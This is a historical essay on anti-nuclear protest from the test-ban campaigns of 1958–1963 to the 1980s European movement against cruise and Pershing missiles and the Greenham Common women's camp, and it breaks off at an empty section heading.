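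British public opinion had more effect on nuclear testing than on the British bomb. With an election approaching and the public worried about fallout, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan pressed Eisenhower to conclude some kind of test ban, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*, the US State Department's guide to its published papers. But Macmillan also wanted to finish Britain's tests and get American weapons data before giving up testing.

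The main American group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), asked all countries to stop testing and did not ask the United States to disarm alone. Its co-chairmen were Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, and the Quaker Clarence Pickett. It specialised in newspaper advertisements, one of which showed the paediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a small girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". Women Strike for Peace began on 1 November 1961, after the Soviet Union had resumed testing. The organisers estimated that 50,000 women in some sixty cities left their homes and jobs for the day to protest. Many of them talked about radioactive fallout in milk.

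Boyer has no doubt that the organised campaign increased public opposition to testing. But he adds that this opposition weakened whenever relations with Moscow worsened and grew when they improved. In late 1959, during a calm spell, 77 per cent of Americans wanted to continue the test moratorium.

### Why Eisenhower stopped testing

Eisenhower had worried about America's image since the Bravo test. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told the National Security Council in May 1954. But the AEC and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, and he was reluctant to overrule them. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests.

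Four weeks later, Secretary of State Dulles met the government's disarmament advisers. According to the minutes, enclosed in Dulles's *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (1958), he warned that the United States might lose Japan, Germany and Britain over the next few years unless it soon showed that it favoured reducing arms. He asked whether better weapons were worth having "at the cost of moral isolation". General Alfred Gruenther suggested commissioning an authoritative study to prove that fallout was harmless. Others told him that two such studies already existed. One diplomat expected a forthcoming UN report to be overwhelmingly reassuring too, but thought its one or two sentences on genetic danger would get all the headlines. In a State Department memorandum to Eisenhower after the meeting, Dulles wrote that the political losses from more tests appeared to outweigh the "slight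 military gains".

Supporters of testing described the pressure of public opinion in much the same way as Dulles. Their testimony is more convincing than his because they had no wish to flatter the protesters, while he might have been using public opinion to win an argument with the Pentagon. The *Memorandum to the President*, a February 1958 paper in favour of continued tests, complained that people saw a halt as something "righteous world opinion" was forcing on a reluctant America. In July the AEC commissioner Willard Libby and the physicist Edward Teller proposed capping the fallout each superpower released, or allowing only underground tests that put no fallout beyond the test site, to avoid "being forced by public opinion" into stopping completely.

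The Eisenhower administration also had other motives. The *Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President's Special Assistant* enclosed a paper in which the State Department argued that a suspension would also get inspectors into the Soviet Union, hinder other countries' bomb programmes and preserve an American lead in warheads. Eisenhower's science advisers had judged that the United States held this lead, and without their judgment he would probably have found the Pentagon much harder to resist.

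On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did the same, and the moratorium began that autumn as talks opened in Geneva. He had not come to favour disarmament, however. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that in July he was inclined to let the Atomic Energy Commission add any tests it really needed to the current series before politics forced a decision. All three powers rushed to carry out more tests in September and October.

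Dulles was thinking mainly of opinion abroad, so Japanese petitioners and European marchers probably influenced him more than SANE, which was only a few months old. The Soviet halt to testing then made the protesters' complaint urgent. It would have put little pressure on Washington if nobody had minded about fallout, so the protests deserve a good part of the credit for the moratorium.

### Why there was no treaty for five years

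The Geneva talks stalled over inspection. Instruments can detect an explosion in the air from a great distance, but a small underground test looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West agreed that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons. American underground tests that autumn suggested that the threshold for underground tests was nearer 20 kilotons, so inspectors would have to visit many more suspicious sites. But the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and its work was so secret that the mistake took several years to come to light.

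By early 1963 the Americans were officially asking for eight to ten inspections a year, though Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, and Khrushchev had offered two or three. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Protesters could demand a ban, but they had no way to resolve this disagreement over inspections.

The protests made it politically damaging to walk away from the talks. In January 1959 the AEC's new chairman, John McCone, wanted to ban only atmospheric tests until the two sides had solved the inspection problem. Dulles refused, because the Russians could then break off the talks and leave the United States with the blame. Eisenhower came to believe that worldwide anger would eventually force America to stop atmospheric testing, so it was better to get a Soviet promise in return. In April 1959 he offered a ban on atmospheric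 tests, and Khrushchev turned it down.

The Soviet Union broke the testing moratorium on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis. Kennedy resumed underground tests within weeks but waited until April 1962 to test in the atmosphere. Wittner, a historian of the movement, wrote on the History News Network that renewed protest had "rattled" Kennedy into this delay. Kennedy was certainly sensitive about atmospheric testing. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, he asked for a short interval between the announcement and the first explosion to limit publicity, and he worried about photographs of the mushroom cloud. According to the minutes of one meeting, "everyone but the President" thought radiation in milk was no real problem.

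Even so, Kennedy resumed testing after the Soviets did. In his February 1962 *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy*, Dean Rusk had advised that hostile world opinion was not a convincing reason to hold back when national security was at stake. In a poll that Harris (1963) reported in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, 82 per cent of those polled approved of Kennedy's decision. Protest could delay American tests and make them embarrassing, but it could not prevent them once the Soviets had started.

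### What changed in 1963

The Cuban missile crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and in their letters at the end of it they wrote of making progress on arms control. Within months they were deadlocked again. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had offered to accept two to four inspections, but the negotiator insisted he had said eight to ten. The conversations had taken place without an interpreter.

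Norman Cousins, a leader of SANE, was directly involved in the test ban diplomacy. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how he carried messages for Kennedy when he visited Khrushchev on an errand for Pope John XXIII in December 1962. They met again in April 1963, and after six hours of talks Khrushchev accepted that the dispute over the number of inspections was an honest misunderstanding. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a conciliatory speech and wrote a draft for it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June. Khrushchev called it the best by any president since Roosevelt, and the treaty talks in Moscow took less than two weeks. Kennedy's aide Arthur Schlesinger thought the State Department would never have proposed such a speech. But Kennedy already wanted a treaty and was also writing to Khrushchev through secret channels. Cousins probably sped things up, and leading SANE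 had helped make him someone both men would listen to.

Another explanation is that the superpowers wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 nations might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and he was especially worried about China. Cameron argues that the treaty became part of an unspoken bargain after the Cuban missile crisis, in which West Germany stayed non-nuclear and the Soviets left West Berlin alone.

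This explains why both governments wanted a test ban better than it explains why they signed one that allowed underground tests. A country can develop a bomb with such tests. The State Department had objected to the Libby–Teller plan in 1958 partly because it would not hold back new nuclear powers. Some of Kennedy's advisers had the same doubt about a limited ban in 1963, though they thought it "worth a try". Cameron can reply that losing atmospheric tests would still have made a German bomb far more difficult.

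The problem of detection explains why the treaty allowed underground tests. As the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* points out, leaving them out removed the need for the inspections that Moscow feared. Detection does not explain the timing, because monitors could already detect atmospheric tests when Eisenhower offered to ban them in 1959. The change came from Khrushchev, who withheld his consent until the late spring of 1963, by which time he was quarrelling openly with China. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, believed Khrushchev wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only people refusing to cooperate on "this highly emotional subject". Protesters had done much to make it emotional, so they may have made the treaty more useful to Khrushchev without influencing him directly.

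Public support also helped in the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. Harris found 73 per cent in favour of a ban, though only 47 per cent without conditions. Only 10 per cent gave reducing fallout as their reason. A citizens' committee that Cousins helped run campaigned for ratification. The Miller Center's *Meetings*, a catalogue entry for a White House tape, describes Kennedy thanking the committee's members for helping sway opinion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, whose opposition could have led to the treaty's defeat, accepted it on condition that underground testing continued. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

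Wittner treats public pressure as the decisive cause. In a discussion summarised in the Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb*, David Patterson, a former editor of the State Department's published papers, called the movement only one of several important factors. Patterson seems closer to the truth about 1963. Without the protests, the superpowers might still have looked for an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, but they would have had much less reason to choose one that banned only the tests that spread fallout.

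### Testing goes underground

The treaty resembled what Libby and Teller had suggested in 1958 to avoid a complete halt to testing. American officials began preparing larger underground tests in August 1963, the month of the signing. Boyer notes that the United States held more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five before. The comparison exaggerates the change, since the earlier period included a moratorium of nearly three years, but the treaty plainly did not slow weapons development much. A writer in The New York Review of Books called it "a bonanza for the military", because engineers went on to perfect multiple warheads and anti-missile missiles underground. The physicist Bernard Feld thought it both an "ecological blessing" and "an arms-control disaster". France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

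The movement had grown around the harm from fallout, which people could measure in milk and teeth, and the test ban stopped most of it. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 per cent did. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton explained such indifference as "psychic numbing", a deadening of feeling in the face of an unbearable threat. Boyer objects that numbing cannot explain why people were alarmed in 1960 and calm in 1965, when the arsenals were still growing. He points instead to the appearance of progress created by treaties, the disappearance of visible explosions, enthusiasm for nuclear power, and a strategic debate that only specialists could follow.

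The treaty only partly explains the movement's decline. In Britain the decline had begun earlier, with Labour's reversal in 1961, and a Gallup poll six months after the Cuban crisis found public concern about nuclear weapons at its lowest since 1957. The American movement collapsed more quickly. The Student Peace Union's conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates at the start of the decade, but only twenty-five came in the spring of 1964, after which the organization disbanded.

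## How did the European movement of the 1980s grow, and why were the missiles deployed anyway?

CND barely survived the 1960s, and it had fewer than 4,300 national members in 1979, when NATO decided to bring new American missiles to Europe. By 1983 it had about 100,000, and mass movements had also grown up in West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Italy. That October, these movements held some of the biggest demonstrations in Western Europe's history. The first cruise missiles reached Britain on 14 November.

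### Protest and Survive

The British government unintentionally helped to revive the movement by publishing advice on how to survive a nuclear attack. The Home Office booklet *Protect and Survive* (1980) told householders, for instance, to whitewash their windows against the heat and to lean doors against an inside wall as a shelter.

E. P. Thompson, a historian who had left the Communist Party in 1956, wrote the pamphlet *Protest and Survive* in reply to a letter in *The Times* from Michael Howard, a leading military historian. Howard thought that the cruise missile bases might attract a limited Soviet strike, and that without civil defence the resulting "political turbulence" could prevent Britain from retaliating. The pamphlet is in the Cold War International History Project's document collection *The Euromissiles Crisis and the End of the Cold War, 1977-1987* (2009).

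Thompson doubted that such a strike could stay limited. He cited Lord Zuckerman, formerly the government's chief scientific adviser, who had explained that planners measure a missile's accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the shots should land. The other half land outside it, in no predictable pattern. Newspapers were then naming Upper Heyford, less than 15 miles from Oxford, and Lakenheath, just over 20 miles from Cambridge, as likely bases. Thompson concluded that Howard's civil defence was meant less to save lives than to keep the survivors quiet while the government moved on to the next stage of the war.

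He also complained that nobody could get reliable facts. In a Commons debate in January 1980, one Conservative MP said an SS-20 warhead was at least as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, while another said each missile had the force of a hundred such bombs. The true figure for each missile was about thirty. In the same debate, Parliament learned that the government had spent £1,000 million on a secret programme to improve Britain's submarine missiles.

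Some of Thompson's guesses were poor. He supposed that an SS-20 might miss by several miles and that the Soviets would fire thirty or forty missiles at each target. A chapter in Gassert, Geiger and Wentker's *The INF Treaty of 1987* (2021) puts the missile's estimated accuracy at 300 metres. Thompson also thought the invasion of Afghanistan was partly a response to NATO's missile decision, but the Soviet leaders agreed on the invasion the same day NATO met, mainly because their allies in Kabul were losing control. His argument about limited war didn't depend on either claim, since even perfectly accurate strikes could have sent fallout over Oxford or Cambridge.

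Salisbury CND's *Protest and Survive* (2024) says the pamphlet circulated widely and helped to spark the revival. An expanded American edition followed, and Tullos (1982), in a review, called it a "powerful gift" to the growing movement there. But many local groups formed to oppose the missiles without prompting from CND, and some joined it only later.

| Year | CND's national membership |
|---|---|
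| 1977 | 2,168 |
| 1979 | 4,287 |
| 1980 | 9,000 |
| 1981 | 20,000 |
| 1982 | 50,000 |
| 1983 | about 100,000 |
| 1985 | about 110,000 |

CND's local membership is less certain. Some accounts give 250,000, while Berger and LaPorte's *Between Scylla and Charybdis* gives around half a million in more than 1,000 branches. By 1985 CND had 40 full-time staff and an income of £782,000. It had also dropped its old objection to breaking the law, partly under the influence of the women's peace camp at Greenham Common.

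### An appeal to both blocs

At the end of April 1980, Thompson and his allies launched an appeal for European Nuclear Disarmament (END) at the House of Commons. The appeal, printed in full in the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation's *European Nuclear Disarmament*, blamed East and West alike: "Guilt lies squarely upon both parties." It asked the Soviet Union to stop producing the SS-20 and the United States not to go ahead with cruise missiles and Pershing IIs. It also demanded that citizens on both sides be free to join the campaign, and it looked forward to the end of both NATO and the Warsaw Pact.

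The appeal's terms were less even-handed than its tone. It proposed clearing nuclear weapons from Europe "from Poland to Portugal", an area that left out the Soviet Union, where the SS-20s were based. Halting production would have left the existing SS-20s in place, while the West would have had no new missiles. A NATO minister could fairly object to that bargain, though the appeal also called for wider talks on complete disarmament.

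Sixty Labour MPs signed the appeal within a few months, as did the Soviet dissident Roy Medvedev. The campaign that grew out of it, END, was small and bookish, and was nicknamed "Ph.D. CND". Burke's doctoral thesis (2004) describes END as a pressure group that tried to make CND's work more international. Its members thought that the two blocs sustained each other, because each government used the other side's weapons to justify its own and to silence critics at home. On this view, campaigning for peace meant defending dissidents in the East. Bruce Kent, the Catholic priest who became CND's general secretary in 1980, disagreed, arguing that a peace movement should not double as a human rights movement.

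### The movement on the Continent

West Germans had most to fear from a war fought with short-range and intermediate-range weapons, and their country was to receive all the Pershing IIs. *The Krefeld Appeal* (1980) called for public pressure against a build-up that would make central Europe a "nuclear weapons platform for the United States". It eventually collected several million signatures, although critics complained that it ignored the SS-20. The next month, dissatisfied Social Democrats issued *The Bielefeld Appeal* (1980), which said that there had been no serious negotiations and that party members must feel deceived. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, whose 1977 speech had helped to prompt the missile plan, was losing the support of his fellow Social Democrats.

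In the Netherlands the churches led the protests. The Interchurch Peace Council, which Catholics and Protestants ran together, had been campaigning since 1977 to rid the world of nuclear weapons, beginning with the Netherlands. Many of its members normally voted for the Christian Democrats, the party that led most Dutch governments, so Christian Democratic ministers could not dismiss protests by their fellow parishioners as easily as a march of Communists.

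Italy's cruise missiles were to go to Comiso in Sicily, far from the big cities. Large crowds marched in Rome, and activists set up a camp near the base, but the governing parties stayed united behind deployment. Their support mattered outside Italy because West Germany had insisted on not being the only host on the Continent, and the Dutch and the Belgians were wavering.

Denmark and Norway had long refused to keep nuclear weapons on their soil in peacetime, so protesters there attacked NATO's policy. Tapio Juntunen's chapter in the volume by Gassert and colleagues describes how Denmark's minority government depended on a parliament that opposed its nuclear policy. Between 1982 and 1988 parliament forced the government to attach 23 reservations, or "footnotes", to NATO statements. These expressed Danish displeasure but had little effect on what NATO did. They did not show hostility to the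 alliance itself, since 69 per cent of Danes supported membership in 1983. In Norway, arguments over the missiles and a proposed Nordic nuclear-free zone helped bring down the Labour government in 1981.

The demonstrations came in two waves, in October 1981 and October 1983. In Bonn on 10 October 1981, the police counted 250,000 people and the organisers 300,000. CND put its London march two weeks later at 250,000. For the 1983 demonstrations, histories usually give 300,000 in London and 550,000 in The Hague, in a country of 14 million. The often repeated total of three million across Europe that month comes from David Cortright, a scholar of peace movements who was then running the American group SANE. Most of these figures came from the organisers and are probably too high, but the crowds were enormous even by police counts.

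### Independent groups in the East

Communist governments organised rallies against American missiles through official peace committees but did not tolerate people who criticised Soviet ones. Ford (2025), in *Struggling with The Bomb*, quotes a Soviet Peace Committee official as saying that "public opinion and official opinion are the same in our society".

A few people organised anyway. In East Germany, the dissident scientist Robert Havemann and the pastor Rainer Eppelmann wrote the *Berlin Appeal* (1982), which called for all of Europe to become a nuclear-free zone. About eighty members of the opposition signed it. END's supporters translated it and paid for an advertisement in *The Times*, hoping that publicity abroad would protect the signatories. Small independent groups also appeared in Moscow and Hungary in 1982.

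Contact with Westerners could be dangerous for East German peace activists. In December 1983 Barbara Einhorn, an END member who taught at the University of Sussex, visited a group in East Berlin called Women for Peace. The border police arrested her as she left and confiscated her notes. The authorities soon sent her back to Britain but imprisoned two of the women she had met, Bärbel Bohley and Ulrike Poppe.

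END's yearly conventions exposed the same problem. At the first, in Brussels in 1982, most seats for East Europeans stayed empty because their governments had refused them passports. END then decided to invite the official committees as guests while keeping up its contacts with dissidents. At Perugia in 1984, the few dissidents who managed to attend reminded their hosts that the officials they were talking to represented dictatorships. Three of END's five working groups on the East, those for the Soviet Union, Poland and Czechoslovakia, refused to deal with officials. *Giving Real Life to Helsinki Accords*, a later statement by campaigners inspired by the appeal, admitted that acting as though Europe were already united repeatedly brought them up against "harsh realities".

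### Two elections and a vote

Governments that supported the missiles won the 1983 elections in Britain and West Germany. Helmut Kohl, a Christian Democrat, had replaced Schmidt as chancellor in October 1982, after the liberal Free Democrats changed sides, mainly over economic policy. He promised to carry out NATO's decision and won 48.8 per cent of the vote in March 1983. The Social Democrats got 38.2 per cent. The Greens, who had close ties to the peace movement, entered parliament for the first time with 5.6 per cent.

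Philipp Gassert, in his chapter of Gassert et al., argues that Kohl won because most West Germans believed the Soviets had secretly gained the upper hand with the SS-20. The government called the new missiles *Nachrüstung*, roughly "arming afterwards", to stress that the Soviets had moved first. The movement preferred *Aufrüstung*, or "arming up". In September 1983, 53 per cent of those polled felt anxious about threats from the East. But Gassert goes too far in writing that people had "overwhelmingly accepted" the missiles. Poll results that year varied with the wording of the question, and several polls found majorities against deployment. Many people also voted for Kohl because of unemployment.

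On 22 November 1983 the Bundestag, the West German parliament, approved deployment by 286 votes to 226. The Social Democrats, now in opposition, voted against the policy their chancellor had begun. The first Pershing II parts arrived almost at once. On 23 November the Soviet delegation walked out of the missile talks in Geneva.

The Labour Party was the British movement's strongest ally, but also a liability. Labour adopted unilateral disarmament at its 1982 conference, a few months after victory in the Falklands had made Margaret Thatcher's government popular. In the June 1983 election, Labour won only 27.6 per cent of the vote. Thatcher's Conservatives won 42.4 per cent and, because the opposition was divided, a majority of 144 seats.

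Polls suggest why Labour gained so little from the missiles' unpopularity. In early 1983 surveys generally found that more than half of British people opposed cruise missiles, but support for unilateral disarmament was 31 per cent in September 1982 and only 21 per cent the following January. Many people therefore opposed the American missiles but wanted Britain to keep its own nuclear weapons, a position neither main party offered. CND campaigned against both because its members thought all nuclear weapons were wrong, but this allowed the government to answer objections to cruise missiles by attacking unilateralism, which was a much easier target. A campaign against cruise missiles alone might have attracted more voters, though perhaps fewer of the committed activists CND relied on.

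Few people chose a party because of its position on the missiles. Governments also had more reason to go ahead with deployment as the protests grew, because by 1983 cancelling the missiles would have looked like a NATO defeat by both Moscow and the marchers. They could also point out that Moscow had rejected Reagan's zero option.

### Where protest made a difference

| Country | Missiles planned | What happened |
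|---|---|---|
| Britain | 160 cruise | First arrivals in November 1983 |
| West Germany | 108 Pershing II, 96 cruise | First Pershing IIs in November 1983 |
| Italy | 112 cruise | First missiles operational in March 1984 |
| Belgium | 48 cruise | First 16 arrived in March 1985 |
| Netherlands | 48 cruise | None ever arrived |

The Belgian government repeatedly postponed its final decision under pressure from protesters and Flemish Christian Democrats. It approved deployment only in March 1985, when the missiles were almost on their way. They still arrived close to NATO's original timetable, so the protests delayed the decision much more than the deployment.

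The Netherlands offers the strongest evidence of the movement's influence. Dutch cabinets had avoided a decision since 1979 because enough Christian Democratic members of parliament opposed the missiles to threaten any coalition that accepted them. In June 1984 Prime Minister Ruud Lubbers said the Netherlands would take its 48 missiles only if the Soviet Union had more than 378 SS-20s on 1 November 1985. Opponents used the delay to gather about 3.75 million signatures, more than a quarter of the population. On that date NATO counted 441 SS-20s, and Lubbers agreed to deployment by the end of 1988, but the INF Treaty was signed in December 1987, before any missiles had arrived.

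Without the protests, a Dutch government would very probably have accepted the missiles in 1979 and received them before the treaty. Protest movements can rarely show a clearer effect, but it was a small one, as the 48 missiles were 8 per cent of NATO's total and the alliance managed without them. Unlike CND, the Dutch movement had many supporters inside the governing party, and Dutch coalitions could fall if a few members rebelled. In Britain, Thatcher had a majority of 144, and very few Conservatives disagreed with her about the missiles.

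Lubbers had also offered to keep the missiles out of the Netherlands if the Soviet Union stopped adding SS-20s. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, announced that autumn that the number facing Europe was back to its June 1984 level. But the Dutch were counting every SS-20, including those in Asia.

NATO made a smaller concession to public opinion too. Five days after the marches of 22 October 1983, its ministers met at Montebello in Canada and decided to withdraw 1,400 older nuclear warheads from Europe and modernise what remained. Military planners had their own reasons to retire old weapons, but the timing also suited NATO politically.

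### The campaign against CND

Michael Heseltine, who became defence secretary in January 1983, set up a unit called Defence Secretariat 19 to explain the government's nuclear policy to the public. He was good at publicity and did not leave the argument to generals. Private groups used rougher tactics. The Coalition for Peace through Security commissioned polls, heckled marchers from the roof of its Whitehall office and flew a banner reading "Help the Soviets, Support CND!" over a CND festival. It accused the movement of taking Soviet money but refused to say where its own money came from.

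It is hard to tell how much any of this achieved. Support for unilateralism had already fallen to 21 per cent by January 1983, before Heseltine's unit began work, so the unit can't have caused the fall. Labour's troubles and the Falklands War are more likely explanations.

The security service, MI5, was also watching CND. From the late 1960s until the mid-1970s it had classed the group as "communist-controlled", and later softened this to "communist-penetrated". Cathy Massiter, who ran the surveillance of CND from 1981 to 1983, resigned and described the operation on Channel 4 in 1985. MI5 had tapped the telephone of John Cox, a Communist and former chairman of CND, and so heard his conversations with Kent and with Joan Ruddock, CND's chair. It had also placed an agent, Harry Newton, in CND's office. Newton believed that Kent might secretly be a Communist, but Massiter found no evidence of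 this.

MI5 recorded Ruddock in its files as a contact of a hostile intelligence service because she had once given an interview to a Soviet journalist whom it suspected of working for the KGB. Massiter said that MI5 investigated CND more for its political importance than for any real threat to security. CND's leaders took the government to court over the telephone tap and lost.

### Did Moscow steer the movement?

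The Soviet Union tried to influence the Western peace movement. It funded the World Peace Council, an international body that had campaigned against Western weapons since around 1950, and allied Communist parties did similar work in their own countries. The German Peace Union, a small party that helped launch the Krefeld Appeal, depended on East German money. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence, later wrote that his service had helped finance Generals for Peace, a group of retired NATO officers. The Danish government said in 1982 that a Soviet diplomat had offered to pay for newspaper advertisements in which Danish artists called for a Nordic nuclear-free zone.

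Ford, a former American arms control official and a stern critic of the movement, thinks Moscow's greatest success was its earlier campaign against the neutron bomb, which President Carter shelved in 1978. Soviet officials were proud of the campaign, but Carter might have shelved the bomb without it. He had his own doubts about the weapon, and European governments were reluctant to say publicly that they wanted it.

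Lord Chalfont, a former British disarmament minister, went much further, claiming that Moscow gave peace groups in Europe £100 million a year. Kent replied that if so, none of it was reaching "our grotty little office in Finsbury Park". CND's total income in 1983 was £461,000.

Berger and LaPorte tested the charge of Soviet control against interviews and the files of the Stasi, the East German secret police. They found that the Stasi had informers in the British movement and that some CND leaders were embarrassingly friendly to East Germany. Kent praised the country in *The Guardian* for turning a missile base into a holiday home, and in 1987 a CND delegation wrongly reported that the regime was reforming. But Communists made up only 0.3 per cent of CND's members in 1985. Vic Allen, who gave the Stasi inside information, stood for the chair that year as the Communists' candidate and came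 last of five. Berger and LaPorte conclude that the charge "cannot be upheld".

Other historians have used the same archives to argue that the infiltration was serious. Secret police files need careful reading because officers had reason to exaggerate their influence to their superiors, and the KGB's records remain mostly closed. The files on END are more convincing because they show that the Stasi considered it a major enemy and believed the American government was funding it. The movement also paid for advertisements in *The Times* to publicize East German dissidents, which it is unlikely to have done under Moscow's control.

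Claudia Kemper, writing in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, notes that Reagan also openly hinted that the Soviets were manipulating the American freeze campaign. The FBI investigated and reported in 1983 that the Soviets had tried to influence the campaign but did not control it.

Ford agrees that Moscow did not run the Western movement. He makes the better argument that protest puts pressure on governments that have to win elections and almost none on dictatorships, so even a sincere movement that condemns both sides will weaken only one. END's members understood this, which is partly why they worked so hard to find allies in the East. They could publicise those allies and sometimes help to get them out of prison, but no Eastern group was nearly strong enough to make the Soviet leaders give up an SS-20.

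## What happened at Greenham Common?

RAF Greenham Common was an American air base outside Newbury, about 60 miles west of London, where 96 of Britain's 160 cruise missiles were to be based. In September 1981 a few dozen protesters walked there from Wales, and some of them stayed. Their camp soon became women-only and lasted nineteen years. The missiles still arrived, but the camp made them hard to move in secret. Two of the women also won a case against the government in Britain's highest court.

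### The march from Cardiff

Ann Pettitt, who lived in rural Wales with two small children, came up with the idea for the march. She and three other women organised it as Women for Life on Earth. CND turned down their request for £250, according to Lacuna's *Memories of a Protest*, an account based on interviews. On 27 August, 36 women, four men and four children in pushchairs left Cardiff City Hall, according to *Yr Ymgyrch yn Parhau! (The Struggle Continues!)* (Titcombe, 2018), a doctoral thesis about Welsh women in the protest.

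The marchers complained that the government had accepted the missiles without consulting voters. Hardly any journalists took notice of their 110-mile walk, so the women decided to imitate the suffragettes. Early on 5 September, four of them chained themselves to the fence by the main gate, where the guard on duty mistook them for the cleaners.

The marchers demanded a televised debate with the defence secretary. The government replied that selected universities had already discussed the subject and that there was no need to consult the public. The base commander told the women that they could stay "as long as you like". None of them had planned to stay, but local supporters brought tents and food. A debate would have been a small concession for the government, and the marchers might well have gone home after it.

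That October, Pettitt and others walked on to London to earn a two-minute slot at CND's rally in Hyde Park. Pettitt asked women to come to Greenham for an hour, a day or a week.

### Women only

In January 1982 Newbury District Council gave notice that it would go to court to evict the camp. Some of the women argued that the police would be rougher if men were there, and that men would be more likely to hit back. Another reason for excluding men, which Walker mentions in *‘Take The Toys Away From The Boys’*, was that women did not want to end up cooking and cleaning for them.

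According to Lynne Jones, who was there, the people living at the camp met in a caravan during a heated weekend in February and agreed to make it women-only for two weeks, then review the decision. By the time of the review, those who disagreed had left. Men could still visit during the day at most of the later camps around the base. Some members would have preferred women to lead the camp without excluding men (Navickas 2023, *Legal and historical geographies of the Greenham Common protest camps*).

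The decision brought the camp a great deal of publicity but probably did little to prevent violence. Women later described police and bailiffs stamping on their fingers and breaking their ribs.

On 22 March 1982 about 250 women sat in the road to stop workers entering the base to prepare for the missiles, and the police arrested 34 of them. Until then the protesters had mostly let traffic in and out.

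### Embrace the Base

For the third anniversary of NATO's decision, the women planned to join hands around the base's nine-mile fence, which would take roughly 10,000 people. They sent out a chain letter asking each recipient to copy it to ten friends. On 12 December 1982 about 30,000 women came, and they tied baby clothes, toys and family photographs to the wire. Several thousand stayed to blockade the base the next day, and the police dragged them away from the gates.

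At dawn on New Year's Day 1983, 44 women climbed the fence and danced on top of the unfinished missile silos, which were actually large earth-covered garages for the mobile launchers. The courts sent 36 of them to prison. A photograph of the women holding hands in a circle became the best-known image of the camp. Other women got into the base dressed as snakes in February, and 200 held a picnic there in animal costumes in April.

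The toys and photographs presented the protesters as mothers defending their children. Walker argues this gave them a standing that military experts could not take away, and let them treat the generals as irresponsible boys. The image of motherhood also brought in many women who had never been on a demonstration. But some feminists disliked it because it seemed to confirm that women should speak in public only as mothers. Others thought women should pursue equality at home and at work before taking on the Pentagon.

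The maternal imagery also gave opponents an easy reply. They asked why the mothers were not at home with their children, and accused those who brought children to the camp of exposing them to squalor. The imagery also did not fit many of the women living there, who saw nuclear weapons as a product of male power and wanted to change much more than defence policy.

### The fence and the missiles

The women had agreed to be non-violent, but they disagreed about whether damaging property was violence. Some thought using bolt cutters, which the women code-named "black cardigans", undermined the whole protest. Sarah Hipperson, who helped plan the largest fence-cutting, told Lacuna that the authorities "took us seriously thereafter".

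That action took place on 29 October 1983. Navickas, who worked from Home Office files, says about 400 women cut down 2,000 yards of fence and the police arrested 197. Lacuna reports that 2,000 women brought down half the fence, which would be more than four miles. Both sides had reasons to adjust the figures in their favour, but by either account a long stretch of fence was down two weeks before the missiles were due. Defence Secretary Michael Heseltine then confirmed that intruders risked being shot.

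The first missiles arrived on 14 November. On 11 December some 50,000 women surrounded the base with mirrors to reflect it back at itself. Many pulled at the fence, and the police arrested hundreds. The camp never drew such a large crowd again. Rebecca Johnson, who lived there for five years, remembered reporters asking how it felt to have failed.

### Gates without leaders

As building work spread to other entrances, women set up more camps outside them and named each one after a colour. Yellow Gate, at the main entrance, had the water supply and the postal address, and dealt with most of the press. The women at Blue Gate were younger and rather punk. Orange Gate attracted Quakers and older peace campaigners. Green Gate was mystical and separatist, and did not let men in even during the day. These reputations were only loosely accurate, but they helped newcomers choose where to stay.

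The camp had no elected leaders or membership list, and a woman who did not want to give the police her name might call herself Bridget Evans. This made the protest hard to suppress. The government had badly damaged the Committee of 100 by jailing six organisers in early 1962, but at Greenham other women replaced those who went to prison. Government lawyers complained that "the shifting character of the population" made it difficult even to sue for trespass.

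The lack of structure caused problems inside the camp. Titcombe draws on the feminist writer Jo Freeman, who argued that groups without formal structures still have elites, which are harder to remove because nobody elected them. The decision to exclude men seems a fair example, since whoever happened to be living at the camp that weekend made it for everyone who came later.

### The evictions

The authorities had trouble removing the camp because the land outside the fence had more than one owner. The district council owned part of the common, and the Department of Transport owned the roadside verge. Each could evict the women only from its own land, so when one did, they moved to the other's.

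The council cleared the common in May 1982, and the women moved to the verge. The Department of Transport cleared the verge that September and banked it up with earth, so the women moved back to the common. In 1983 the council revoked the public's right of access to the common and obtained an injunction against 21 women. On 4 April 1984 television crews from around the world filmed a much larger eviction. The women picked up what they could and moved across the road, though many reports treated the eviction as the end of the camp.

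After that the bailiffs came more often, sometimes several times a day, and threw bedding and shelters into a rubbish truck that the women called "the muncher". Most residents now lived in "benders", shelters made of bent branches and plastic sheeting that they could take down quickly. A supporter wrote in March 1985 that only four camps were left, each with "a small handful of tired and depressed women". Together the evictions probably did more to shrink the protest than the prison sentences did, though no single eviction ended it.

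### Newbury and the newspapers

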